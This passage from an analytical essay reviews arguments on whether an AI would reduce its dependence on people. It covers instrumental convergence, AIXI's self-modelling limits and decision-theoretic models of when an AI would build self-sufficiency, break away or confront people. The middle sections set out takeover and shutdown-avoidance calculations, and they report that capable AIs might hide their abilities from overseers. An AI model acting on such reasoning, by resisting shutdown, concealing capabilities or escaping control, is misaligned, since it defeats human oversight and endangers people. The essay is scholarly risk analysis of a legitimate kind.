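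Each of those programs takes AIXI's actions as input and returns the next observation. AIXI therefore always reasons about a world that it affects from outside. It also cannot represent itself as part of that world, because no program can compute everything AIXI computes.

This leads to what AI safety researchers call the anvil problem. A robot controlled by AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what would happen, because it considers no hypothesis in which its reasoning happens inside that computer. It could not learn from the mistake, since it would make no further observations.

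AIXI does have something like an estimate of its chance of dying. Some of the programs it considers stop producing observations, so the probabilities it gives to the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suffering in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that it will die. Death then counts as a reward of zero. AIXI therefore tries to stay alive if all its rewards are positive and to die if they are all negative, even though adding a constant to every reward would normally leave an agent's preferences unchanged. They also found that the longer AIXI survives, the more confident it becomes that it will keep surviving. An AI that learned this way from thirty years of uninterrupted electricity would think an interruption less likely in year thirty-one than it had in year one, even if the electricity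 company were close to bankruptcy.

So the ability to predict almost anything does not automatically include an understanding of one's own situation. But AIXI is a poor guide to machines engineers could build. A real AI is a program on a computer, and it can consider hypotheses about computers, including the one it runs on. It does not need a complete model of itself, only to represent that its actions come from certain machines in a certain building and would stop if the power went out. An AI that had learned from human writing could work this out from ordinary evidence, such as an electricity bill.

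In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on his paper, Omohundro argues that AIs would want detailed models of themselves. He reasons that a change to an AI's own software affects everything it does afterwards, so it should understand itself thoroughly before making one. This gives an AI with a rough self-model a reason to improve it, but doesn't explain how a system like AIXI, which cannot represent its own hardware, would acquire a self-model in the first place.

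### Paying for independence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who expect superintelligence to be disastrous for humanity, argue that an AI could become completely self-sufficient without having to build an industry from nothing, which would take enormous resources. In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they guess that an AI could "piggyback" on human infrastructure while it developed something better. It could use existing robots to build more efficient robot factories, or existing DNA synthesis laboratories to make its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed anything from humans.

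They add that AIs would not need decades to raise a workforce, since many copies of a trained AI can run at once. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released it.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, an AI could spread the work over many steps, each supplying some of the resources for the next, much like a "cheap lunch" in the formal model. It would still depend on people for most of the way. However, they assume that the AI can take control of the machines it needs, and they don't estimate how long the change would take. Copying software does not produce machines that can do physical work, and Lee's doubts about repairs and tacit skill apply to the machines an AI would borrow as well as to those it would build. Bostrom is more cautious. He says that agents without easy ways of acquiring resources, or of turning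 them into useful infrastructure, may often find the investment not worth making.

Gallow objects to the common inference that an agent will pursue whatever would help it achieve its aims. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his, but he is not trying to become one because he would rather have the time. Some people have told him that a superintelligence could acquire resources and technology at little cost. He replies that a cost is something an agent does not want, so saying that its costs are low already assumes something about its desires.

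He is right that intelligence alone does not determine what an agent counts as a loss. But once we know the agent's goal, we know what it would count as a loss, and greater ability usually makes those losses smaller. An AI that wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible loses some digits whenever it stops to build a robot, and a more capable AI loses fewer because it finishes the robot sooner. The example of the AI with the probe is unusually favourable to the argument because that AI has almost nothing to do for fifty years, so it loses almost nothing by spending time on other work.

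The early accounts defend the fifth premise, about searching and acting, the least. In his talk, Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, which makes the premise true by definition. Bostrom says that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons, but allows that even a superintelligence might not be fully rational about means and ends in every domain. Omohundro also argues that AIs would want to become rational. If that argument succeeded, it would support the premise.

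### Would almost any goal do?

The premises so far have been about particular AIs, but instrumental convergence is a claim about nearly all of them. Gallow tests it by imagining a superintelligence called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. He represents her desires by giving each possible world (a complete way things might turn out) a number for how well it satisfies her. He draws these numbers independently at random, each from a distribution that is symmetric around the same average. Sia is perfectly rational and chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

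Gallow proves that if Sia has only two options, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. For example, she is as likely to buy a power station as not to buy one, whatever the consequences. With three or more options, she is more likely to choose some than others, and Gallow finds three biases in her choices.

Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. For this result Gallow assumes that the numbers come from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ. If act A leads to world W with probability P(W), the standard deviation of its expected utility, taken over the desires Sia might have, is:

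σ × √(Σ P(W)²)

The standard deviation of an act's expected value is σ if the act has one certain result, but half of σ if it has four equally likely results, because good and bad values partly cancel out. The act with the certain result is therefore more often the best option, and more often the worst. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%, where an unbiased choice would give each about 33%. Gallow also cautions against assuming that gaining resources leaves less to chance. If Sia would be very disruptive, her survival might leave more to chance than her death.

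She is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose she will later choose between prizes a and b, and changing her desires now would make her pick a. If she keeps them, she can pick whichever prize she currently prefers. The random numbers could make her dislike keeping her desires for its own sake. But keeping them gives her the better of two outcomes, and changing them gives her only one. If all three values come from the same distribution, the better of those two will be higher than the third two times out of three.

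For a similar reason, Sia tends to choose acts that leave her more choices later. Suppose she can take one prize now or wait and choose among nine others, and the values of all ten are drawn from the same distribution. She will take the first prize only a tenth of the time.

But the option that leaves more choices open isn't always the safe one. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. If her desires are random, she is more likely to play, because playing leads to more possible futures. Gallow concludes that these biases support Bostrom's fears weakly at best.

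The bias towards keeping desires matters most for the question of dependence, because it gives Sia some reason to avoid relying on people who might retrain her. It gives her no similar reason to avoid relying on technicians or electricity, unless people use their control of these supplies to force her to change her goals.

A defender of the argument can reply that random numbers are a poor model of goals. The AI with the probe gives the same value to two worlds that differ only in what somebody in Peru eats for breakfast. Random sampling gives those worlds unrelated values, so almost every agent it produces cares about a vast number of unrelated details. Goals that a person could describe usually make a world's value depend on a few features, such as how many chess games the robot wins. When they do, the same electricity and computers can help in many situations, and two different goals can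 call for the same means.

The formal model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares has this structure, because utility depends only on the final states of regions and not on how the agent brought them about. Gallow thinks this is unrealistic, because a real agent might care about its actions as well as their result. Each description fits some possible agents, so the reply supports convergence for goals with this structure, but somebody has to show that AIs will have such goals. Gallow grants that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to perform it than to have some random desire, and he ends by calling for empirical work on what AI systems will want.

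### More than what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin questions what it means to say that resources help with almost any goal. On a common view, an action promotes a goal if it raises the probability that the agent will achieve it above some baseline. Philosophers have proposed using the probability if the agent did nothing as that baseline. Sharadin describes a job applicant who will get the post only if he does nothing. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, but it cannot raise the probability above the baseline, because the baseline is the probability if he does nothing.

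Sharadin's solution is always to name the alternative. Doing X rather than Y promotes goal G if:

P(G | X) > P(G | Y)

Sharadin then applies this to the claim that almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. The claim is plausible if the alternative is acquiring none, but it is dangerous only if the agent must choose between those two extremes. A reason to acquire extreme amounts rather than moderate ones would be more worrying, but Sharadin says that many goals provide no such reason. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

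Bostrom's paperclip example suggests an answer. A million dollars would not make it easier to pay for the gum, but the buyer could use the money to guard against being robbed on the way, which would very slightly raise the chance of success. Under Sharadin's definition, any increase is enough to give the buyer a reason to get the money. Bostrom's claim then technically holds, but the reason is so weak that a small drawback or competing aim could outweigh it. Sharadin expects such reasons to be extremely weak, if they exist at all.

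The five-premise argument already compares specific alternatives, so Sharadin's objection does not defeat it, but the objection does affect how far an AI would go to reduce its dependence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the AI with the probe has a 60% chance of success if it relies on the company. A private power station, a warehouse of spare chips and a few repair robots raise this to 90%. A complete industry, with its own mines and chip factories, raises it to 91%. If success is worth 100 units to the AI, the first step is worth taking if its drawbacks total less than 30 units, and the second only if they total less than 1. An AI with a fifty-year goal could therefore have a strong reason to need people less but almost no reason to become self-sufficient in Cotra's sense. An argument that it would become fully self-sufficient has to assume that its goal has no end date, or that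 people remain a serious threat after the first step.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on AI risk often treat as one. Goal Realization is the claim that some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that fears of a catastrophe require the last claim and that none of the leading defences he examines establishes it.

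Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI might have similar commitments. The usual response is that designers will fail to give AIs the right values. Thorstad accepts that they will fail to some degree, but points out that an AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would also have the wrong values. For a catastrophe, an AI's values would have to be so wrong that it would accept the disempowerment of humanity to achieve its goals.

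He doubts that today's methods lead to errors of that size. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, what it would do if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The answer is evidence that the model understands what people want from such an instruction, but it is weaker evidence about what a much more capable system would do when it could act on its own. Bostrom argues that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal, and an AI could know that an act was wrong without caring. Thorstad's point about the burden of proof still holds, because the possibility of an uncaring AI does not make one likely.

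Thorstad also examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Their theorem concerns an agent that moves between states and receives some reward in each. They define a state's power as roughly the average reward the agent could collect from there on, across many possible ways of assigning rewards. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. Suppose the agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so that it prefers to be shut down. If we shuffle these numbers among the states, the 3 will usually land on a state other than shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove that, across such shuffles, states with more options tend to have more power, and that avoiding shutdown is the best choice in at least as many shuffles as accepting it.

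Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it has, and that rearranging them tells us little about what it will do. He also proposes replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem favours going there. If a defender accepts this result, people could make AIs safe by offering them a Dreamland. The defender could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see all these harmless states as much alike, but the original argument depended on counting states as though each might be the agent's favourite.

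The five-premise argument depends on what a particular AI wants and whether relying on people makes the AI less likely to get it, not on a count of states. Dreamland would therefore appeal to the AI with the probe only if it could analyse the pictures there. The argument's conclusion is also much weaker than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. An AI could buy a power station and train repair robots without trying to disempower anyone, and Thorstad's bank example has little force against purchases that are legal and harm nobody. To refute this weaker conclusion, he would have to show that the AI lacked a lasting goal, trusted its managers for good reason, or cared about remaining dependent on them.

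## When removing dependence would pay, and when it would be self-destructive

An AI with a good reason to depend less on people still has to decide when to act. If it attacks the people who supply it before it can replace them, it loses the supplies as well. Yudkowsky has warned that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-term effects of AI, published an essay replying that both sides can lose a conflict, and that an AI that killed everybody today would probably doom itself too.

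### The self-destruction argument

An AI that killed everyone would lose the people who run the power grid and those whose unwritten skills keep chip factories going. It would be left with a limited stock of working GPUs, the processors most AI systems run on, and nobody to keep them powered. GPUs last about five to seven years.

One objection is that a very capable AI could work out the missing skills for itself. AI Impacts accepts that the AI might, but says it could not be confident without trying, so it would be staking its whole future on skills it had never used. Robots with good hands would reduce this risk but not remove it, since most people have hands that could do chip work and still cannot do it.

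The AI could instead practise the work first and kill people afterwards. AI Impacts answers that people would notice this much more easily than an AI lying about its goals, because a chip factory is hard to hide. That answer is weaker if people arrange the practice themselves. An AI might learn the work openly, on its owner's orders, in the autonomous chip factories that Samsung and SK hynix are planning, without giving anyone a reason to object.

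The AI might also enslave people with the right skills, or persuade them to help, until it had learned what they know. AI Impacts replies, much as Cotra does, that so many workers in so many countries would be hard to control.

Finally, the AI might not care whether it survives. But people who fear that an AI would kill everyone for their resources usually assume that it has long-term goals, which would also give it a reason to survive. An AI without such goals would have less reason either to kill everyone or to survive. AI Impacts does not find this completely reassuring, because people sometimes kill others and then themselves. An AI that planned badly could also kill people and wreck the grid before discovering that it needed the grid's engineers.

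A commenter on the essay complained that it didn't try to "think from the AI's perspective", as someone who had the problem and wanted to solve it would. The commenter agreed that an AI would need a habitable Earth for more than zero days, and thought the interesting question was how many. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint about people who start from a pleasant outcome and then look for reasons an AI would want it.

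An AI that wanted to stop depending on people would need chip factories only by the time its existing chips wore out, so it could act before it had them if it was confident of getting them in time. If every other use of electricity stopped, the fuel already at the power stations would last the data centres much longer, and the AI could take chips from the world's other computers. It might then have years to learn to make chips. It would have to weigh the risk of not learning in time against the risks of waiting. If it waited, people might shut it down, or a rival AI with different goals might take control of the world's computers first.

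### Staying, building or breaking away

An example with invented numbers shows how these risks trade off. Suppose an AI wants to make accurate weather forecasts, whether or not anyone reads them. It gains 1 unit of value for each year it runs, and its goal has no end date. If there is a probability h each year that something puts an end to it, its chance of still running after t years is (1 − h)^t. With a discount factor of γ, its future is worth:

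V = 1 + γ(1 − h) + γ²(1 − h)² + … = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − h))

The AI has three options. It can stay dependent on people, with a 2% chance each year that somebody ends it. It can spend ten years building up self-sufficiency. During those years the danger is 5%, because people may notice and object, and afterwards it falls to 0.1%. Or it can break away from people immediately, which works with a probability of 5% and also brings the danger down to 0.1%. If the break fails, the AI gets nothing. The values are:

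Stay = 1 / (1 − 0.98γ)

Build = [1 − (0.95γ)^10] / (1 − 0.95γ) + (0.95γ)^10 / (1 − 0.999γ)

Break away = 0.05 / (1 − 0.999γ)

The first term in the formula for building covers the ten dangerous years. The second covers everything after them, reduced to account for the wait and the chance that the AI does not survive those ten years.

| Option | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
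| Stay dependent | 33.6 | 8.5 |
| Build self-sufficiency over ten years | 57.0 | 7.5 |
| Break away at once | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The far-sighted AI builds, even though building gives it a 40% chance of not surviving the ten years, compared with 18% if it stays dependent. The short-sighted AI stays dependent because it gives little weight to safety that would arrive so late. Building and staying are equally good at a γ of about 0.96. Neither AI breaks away early. For the far-sighted AI, breaking away would need a 37% chance of success to be better than staying, and a 63% chance to be better than building.

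The self-destruction argument gives both AIs a reason not to attack now, but it does not give the far-sighted AI a reason to remain dependent. People could change that AI's choice by watching for unexplained power stations and robot factories. If this raised the danger of building them from 5% to a little over 10% a year, the AI would do better to stay dependent.

The far-sighted AI might also do better by waiting. Suppose companies will automate the whole supply chain within ten years for their own profit, and the AI faces only the usual 2% danger in the meantime. If the danger then falls to 0.1%, its future is worth 76.0, more than if it did the building itself. Such an AI would do nothing unusual for ten years. But the danger would fall that far only if people also lost the power to switch the AI off.

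### When staying becomes dangerous

Suppose the far-sighted AI learns that its managers have become nervous, and the yearly danger of staying rises from 2% to 20%. The value of staying drops from 33.6 to 4.8. An immediate break with a 10% chance of success is worth 9.1, so the AI would rather attempt it than stay.

Building could still be better than either. If it also carried a 20% yearly danger for ten years, it would be worth 13.2, and the early break would be worth more only if that yearly danger reached about 24%. A desperate break therefore makes sense mainly for an AI that expects people to shut it down soon and cannot prepare without making them act even sooner.

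This complicates the advice to watch for AIs that are building. Watching discourages building if people shut down only the AIs they catch. If people become more willing to shut down every capable AI, they also make staying more dangerous and an early attack more attractive.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out a similar comparison in general terms. His AI receives the same reward in every period, and people shut it down with probability p in each period unless it has taken control. Taking control costs it C, measured in periods of reward, and always succeeds. The AI gains by taking control if:

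C < γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

Suppose an AI discounts reward by a factor γ per period and has a probability p each period of losing all future reward. It would give up almost 49 periods of reward to remove this threat at γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, but fewer than four at γ = 0.9 and p = 10%. If taking control requires no sacrifice beyond the present period's reward, the AI does it whenever γ is above 1/(1 + √p), which is about 0.91 for p = 1%. An AI with γ = 0.5 would not take control even at p = 50%, because it values the present period's reward more than the future reward it would protect.

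Saklakov concludes that a capable AI with a long time horizon will confront people unless they align or restrain it. But his model often makes confrontation look better than it would be, because in the model takeovers never fail and the AI cannot gradually become more independent. If a failed takeover left the AI with nothing, then at γ = 0.99 and p = 1% it would need a better than 50% chance of success for confrontation to be worthwhile, even if it had no other downside.

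Saklakov also considers how people would respond. If they know that the AI would lose nothing by attacking, they have a reason to shut it down first, and an AI that expects this has a stronger reason to attack. Peace is stable only if the AI would be worse off after attacking. He assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, but mistaken fear could also give the AI a stronger reason to attack, because it responds to the danger it believes it is in.

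Even an agreement that is good for both sides can fail if one of them is growing stronger. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a choice between halting an AI's development now and letting it continue. Continuing might create enough wealth to make everybody better off. But once the AI no longer needs people, it can demand new terms, so people will halt it if they expect to end up with less than they have today. Both sides then lose what they could have gained. A binding promise by the AI would prevent this, but the AI might later outwit whoever enforced it.

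Mohseni also finds that capable AIs will hide their abilities, whatever their goals, if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable and the downside of hiding is small enough. Even an AI that cared about people would hide its abilities, as long as it valued being allowed to continue. People who decide whether to halt an AI based only on its abilities can therefore lose the information they need to decide.

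### Trade and legal rights

If the AI seeks independence because staying dependent is dangerous, people could reduce that danger or make dependence more rewarding. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes doing this through law. Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. A company has good reason to replace an AI whose goals overlap 40% with its own if it can get one whose goals overlap 80%, and the AI about to be replaced has good reason to resist.

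Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. In their illustration, people and AIs get 3,000 each if they leave each other alone and 1,000 each if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that giving AIs a right not to be shut down would work as a remedy. People would lose about as much from such a right as the AI would gain, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it when it became inconvenient. Salib and Goldstein instead propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as corporations can. An AI might then give people a cure for a cancer in exchange for computing power to use as it liked.

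A single sale shows why enforceable contracts matter. Suppose an honest sale gives the buyer and seller 3 each, and no sale leaves them with 1 each. Without contracts, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5, and the seller gets nothing. Expecting this, the two don't trade. If the seller can sue, a buyer who cheats ends up with 2, so honest trade becomes the best choice. Courts could enforce billions of small bargains like this between humans and AIs, though not a promise by one side not to exterminate the other, since nobody would be left to sue. Salib and Goldstein argue that the future gains from these small bargains would soon be worth more than anything either side could seize today.

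Legal standing could change the choice in the weather example. An AI that owned money and paid for its own electricity would no longer depend on a manager's yearly decision. If this cut the danger of staying from 2% to 0.5%, staying would be worth 66.9, more than the 57.0 from building. Staying would be the better choice whenever the danger was below about 0.76%. An AI might get some of this protection without new laws by earning money online and renting servers from many companies. It would then have an interest in keeping the human economy going, though a rival AI could still take over those servers.

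However, trade gives an AI a stronger reason to avoid attacking its partners than to stay dependent on them. A country can buy grain from its neighbours every year and still keep a reserve in case they stop selling. Similarly, an AI could build its own power station and continue to trade with people, and the right to own property would make that easier. The proposal might therefore make AIs less dependent on people while also giving them less reason to fight.

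Salib and Goldstein apply their argument to AIs of moderate power, meaning roughly human level with large margins on both sides. They exclude AIs that could reliably overpower humanity, since these might need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them. But they think even some superintelligent AIs could count as moderate, because comparative advantage might keep people useful to them.

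### Taxing people instead of replacing them

The economist Henry Thompson takes up the harder case, in which nobody can punish the AI. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines an AI that cares nothing for people and wants the zinc they produce. If it takes everything in the first year, it gets a large amount S. After that it gets only a small amount s each year, because people who expect to lose everything stop producing much. It could instead tax them, taking a moderate amount T every year and leaving them enough to make the work worthwhile. Taxing is at least as good for the AI if:

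γ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

With invented values of S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1, the AI taxes people if its discount factor is at least 0.67. Thompson borrows the reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats, whose income depends on how much their subjects produce. If people can move between several powerful AIs, each AI has a further reason to take less. If an AI will have only one opportunity to take anything, people can refuse to produce more than they need. The AI would then have to pay in advance for any surplus, which it will do if it is patient enough.

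Patience makes the AI gentler here, but in the weather example it made the AI build its way out of dependence. Thompson therefore warns that people who design AIs to be short-sighted, to stop them seeking power, may get AIs that take everything at once. The two effects of patience are compatible, because a far-sighted AI could tax people while it needed their zinc and spend some of the proceeds on robots to mine it.

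Thompson's AI does not have that second option. Suppose it did, and that after it had taken everything, robots could supply as much zinc each year as the tax would have brought in. Then s would equal T, the right-hand side of the condition would be 1, and no AI with a discount factor below 1 would choose taxation. Thompson's argument for restraint therefore holds only while people are hard to replace.

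An AI's dependence on people also guarantees them little while it lasts. Thompson calls the taxing AI a rational autocrat and says that, by the same reasoning, an AI that enslaved people would leave them enough to stay productive.

### How long people would stay useful

Mohseni asks when exchange alone could leave people at least as well off as they were before AI existed. Let L be the share of its output that the AI would lose without people's cooperation, and x the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as before. If the AI doesn't care about people and they cannot hurt it, it will agree to give them x only if L is larger than both x and the share needed to keep people and their institutions working.

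Making the AI more capable does not change this condition by itself, because greater ability multiplies what the AI produces both with and without people's help. The condition fails when the AI needs people less. Suppose AI technology makes resources ten times as productive when people use them, so that in Mohseni's calculations people would be as well off as before with a tenth of all resources. A bargain can then benefit both sides if the AI would lose 30% of its output without people, but not if it would lose only 5%.

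People could do badly even when such a bargain exists. An AI that bargains hard will pay them only enough to keep them working, which may be less than they had before. If several groups can supply the same thing, they will undercut one another. The engineers who make the scanners in Veldhoven might be able to demand almost any price, but everyone else would depend on how those engineers, or their employers, chose to share the money.

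Comparative advantage does not remove the problem, because people's work could still be worth less to an AI than the land, food and energy they use, just as the work of Clark's horses no longer paid for their feed. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the If Anyone Builds It piece *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* that the horse population fell by upwards of 80% from its peak around 1910. The horses that remained were still useful for some farm work and sport, or belonged to people who loved them. They point out that a similar collapse in the human population would be the worst thing that has ever happened to humanity.

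Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to be even easier to replace than horses were, because a superintelligence would keep finding better ways to use the same matter and energy. In chess, a person working with an AI now plays better than a person alone but worse than the AI alone. Some people hope AIs would value human advice for its variety, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence could design minds that differ from one another far more than people do.

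Unlike the horses, people still control every important step in making the machines that might replace them. They can use that control to set terms, but it protects them only until AI no longer needs them. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much AI still depends on people for labour, chips and power, and making any binding agreements with AIs before that dependence ends.

He finds a similar pattern in biology. Most complex cells contain mitochondria, which descend from bacteria and supply the cell with energy. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work. Mohseni thinks very unequal partnerships last only if the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction, as farmers do with cattle.

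Mohseni grants that people would lose nothing if an AI that no longer needed them could get everything it wanted without touching anything of theirs. That could be true of an AI whose goal needs only a fixed amount of resources. It is less likely for the weather AI, which could always use more land for sensors and more electricity for computing. It might outbid people for both, so they could lose resources even without violence.

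The arguments so far concern what an AI would choose. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask instead which kinds of AI would become common if AIs competed to spread, even if none of them planned anything. They begin with Butler's claim that machines will be kind because they depend on people. In their model, serving people takes resources that an AI could otherwise use to copy itself, as its rivals do. If people flourish because of its help, its rivals benefit just as much, so dependence alone does not favour helpful AIs.

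Copies of one AI model share the same software and often the same data centres, so a single fault can stop them all. If people first repair the AIs that have helped them, being helpful works like insurance against such faults. This only works if people can tell which AIs have helped, and keep checking even though it takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. The advantage can also disappear if the AIs learn to repair themselves, or become so numerous that human help is spread too thinly to matter.

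One of Lo and Zhao's results gives Butler some support. As long as AIs in the model cannot repair themselves, they cannot drive the human population to zero. If they harm people, fewer people are left to repair them, so their own numbers fall and the harm shrinks. This gradual version of the self-destruction argument holds even if no AI foresees the danger. But because the effect is gradual, it would not protect people from an AI that killed everyone in a day and broke down years later.

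## Whether intelligence and rationality are the same thing

An AI that killed everyone in a day and later broke down for lack of repairs would have made an enormous mistake. Whether a superintelligence could make one depends partly on what "intelligence" means. The fifth premise of the argument about dependence was that the AI searches widely for ways to depend less on people and acts on what it finds. Some definitions of intelligence make this premise almost certain, while others leave it open.

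### Intelligence as success at reaching goals

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "something like instrumental rationality", by which he means skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends. Instrumental rationality is choosing the means that best serve one's goals, given one's beliefs. A highly intelligent agent that regularly chose bad means would therefore be close to a contradiction, but not quite one, because Bostrom allows a superintelligence to have weak spots in some domains.

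His definition also leaves room for other kinds of irrationality. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday, though he cares normally once Tuesday comes. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but says the man could still be very intelligent, since he might be excellent at getting what he wants. Suppose the probe's pictures were due on a Tuesday and the AI waiting for them had the same quirk. For fifty years it would make no effort to ensure that it could receive them, and by Bostrom's definition it could still be superintelligent.

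The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wanted a measure that would work for any machine, and they drew on existing definitions, more than 70 according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) explain that an IQ score would not work because it compares a person with other people. Some machines could be many orders of magnitude better than others, and the average would shift with every advance in technology.

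An environment here is anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Rewards stand in for goals, much as food does when researchers test an animal that they can't give instructions to. The intelligence of an agent π is then a weighted sum over all computable environments μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves its weight. An agent that often chose badly in many simple environments would get a low score, so "intelligent but irrational" is again close to a contradiction.

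If a measure of intelligence weights environments by simplicity, an agent could fail in a particular complicated environment and lose almost none of its score. An environment that takes 20 more bits to describe than another counts only about a millionth as much, and a world with power companies, chip factories and managers would take a great many bits to describe. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the weighting by simplicity. A defender of the measure could reply that an agent good enough to succeed almost everywhere else would probably cope with such a world too. That is plausible, but a high score does not guarantee it.

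AIXI, the ideal reasoner that cannot represent itself as part of the world, shows how large such a gap could be. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents, in which AIXI can come first because nothing in the environments can damage the agent's own computer. An agent can therefore get the highest possible score on this measure without knowing that it runs on electricity.

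Other computer scientists build limits into the definition of intelligence. Pei Wang defines it as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system, in his sense, has to take shortcuts, and some of its choices will be worse than those of an ideal reasoner with unlimited time.

Bostrom's definition makes the fifth premise easy to defend but harder to apply, because it is harder to establish that a real AI is superintelligent. If an AI proved new theorems, designed chips and passed every exam people set it, someone using Bostrom's definition still couldn't say how intelligent it was. They would also have to find out whether it predicts and plans well in pursuit of its own goals, which is most of what the argument about dependence was supposed to show.

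### What intelligence tests measure

Psychologists often describe intelligence in similar terms. One definition, which *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* quotes, calls it "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning and solving problems. But in practice psychologists study it with tests. Alfred Binet's 1905 test gave children 30 short tasks, such as comparing weights, counting coins and remembering digits. A modern descendant, the Stanford-Binet, covers reasoning, knowledge, arithmetic, spatial problems and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Legg and Hutter note that the scores are among the most stable in psychology and predict academic performance well.

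In *What intelligence tests miss*, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West (2014) argue that IQ tests leave out rationality. They distinguish instrumental rationality, which is acting to achieve one's goals, from epistemic rationality, which is holding beliefs that fit the evidence. Researchers have many ways to measure both, but common IQ tests include none of them. If intelligence is what IQ tests measure, a person can be intelligent but irrational, and we need experiments to find out how common such people are.

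A superintelligence, which far exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task, falls between these definitions. Planning is a cognitive task, so it would presumably plan superbly when asked. But being able to plan well is different from being inclined to do so when nobody asks. Psychologists have to separate the two when they study people, because many errors on rationality tests come from people who could easily have found the right answer.

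### How often intelligent people are irrational

The best-known example is a question by Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people say 10 pence, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the total would be £1.20. The correct answer is 5 pence. The arithmetic is easy, yet Frederick found that many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong because they accepted the first answer that came to mind.

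Other errors come from not knowing a method. Suppose a virus infects 1 person in 1,000, and a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of people who don't have it. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, the chance that they have the virus is about 2%, because among 1,000 people about 50 healthy ones would test positive along with the one who is infected. When people are asked for this chance, their most common answer is 95%. In two experiments with over 900 people, Stanovich and West (1998), in *Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?*, found that those who correctly took account of how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false (the 5% here) scored higher on tests of cognitive ability.

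Intelligence does not help with every bias. In seven studies, *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) found no correlation between cognitive ability and many classic biases. These included anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate), the sunk-cost effect (persisting with something because one has already spent money on it), a preference for certainty that violates expected utility theory, and myside bias (judging evidence in a way that favours one's own opinions). All of these could affect a plan that takes decades.

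Cognitive ability did help people avoid some errors. One is probability matching. If a light is red 70% of the time and green otherwise, the best strategy is to guess red every time, which is right 70% of the time. People who instead match the probabilities guess red 70% of the time and green 30% of the time, and are right only 58% of the time. Another is denominator neglect, as when someone prefers 9 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10 because nine is more than one.

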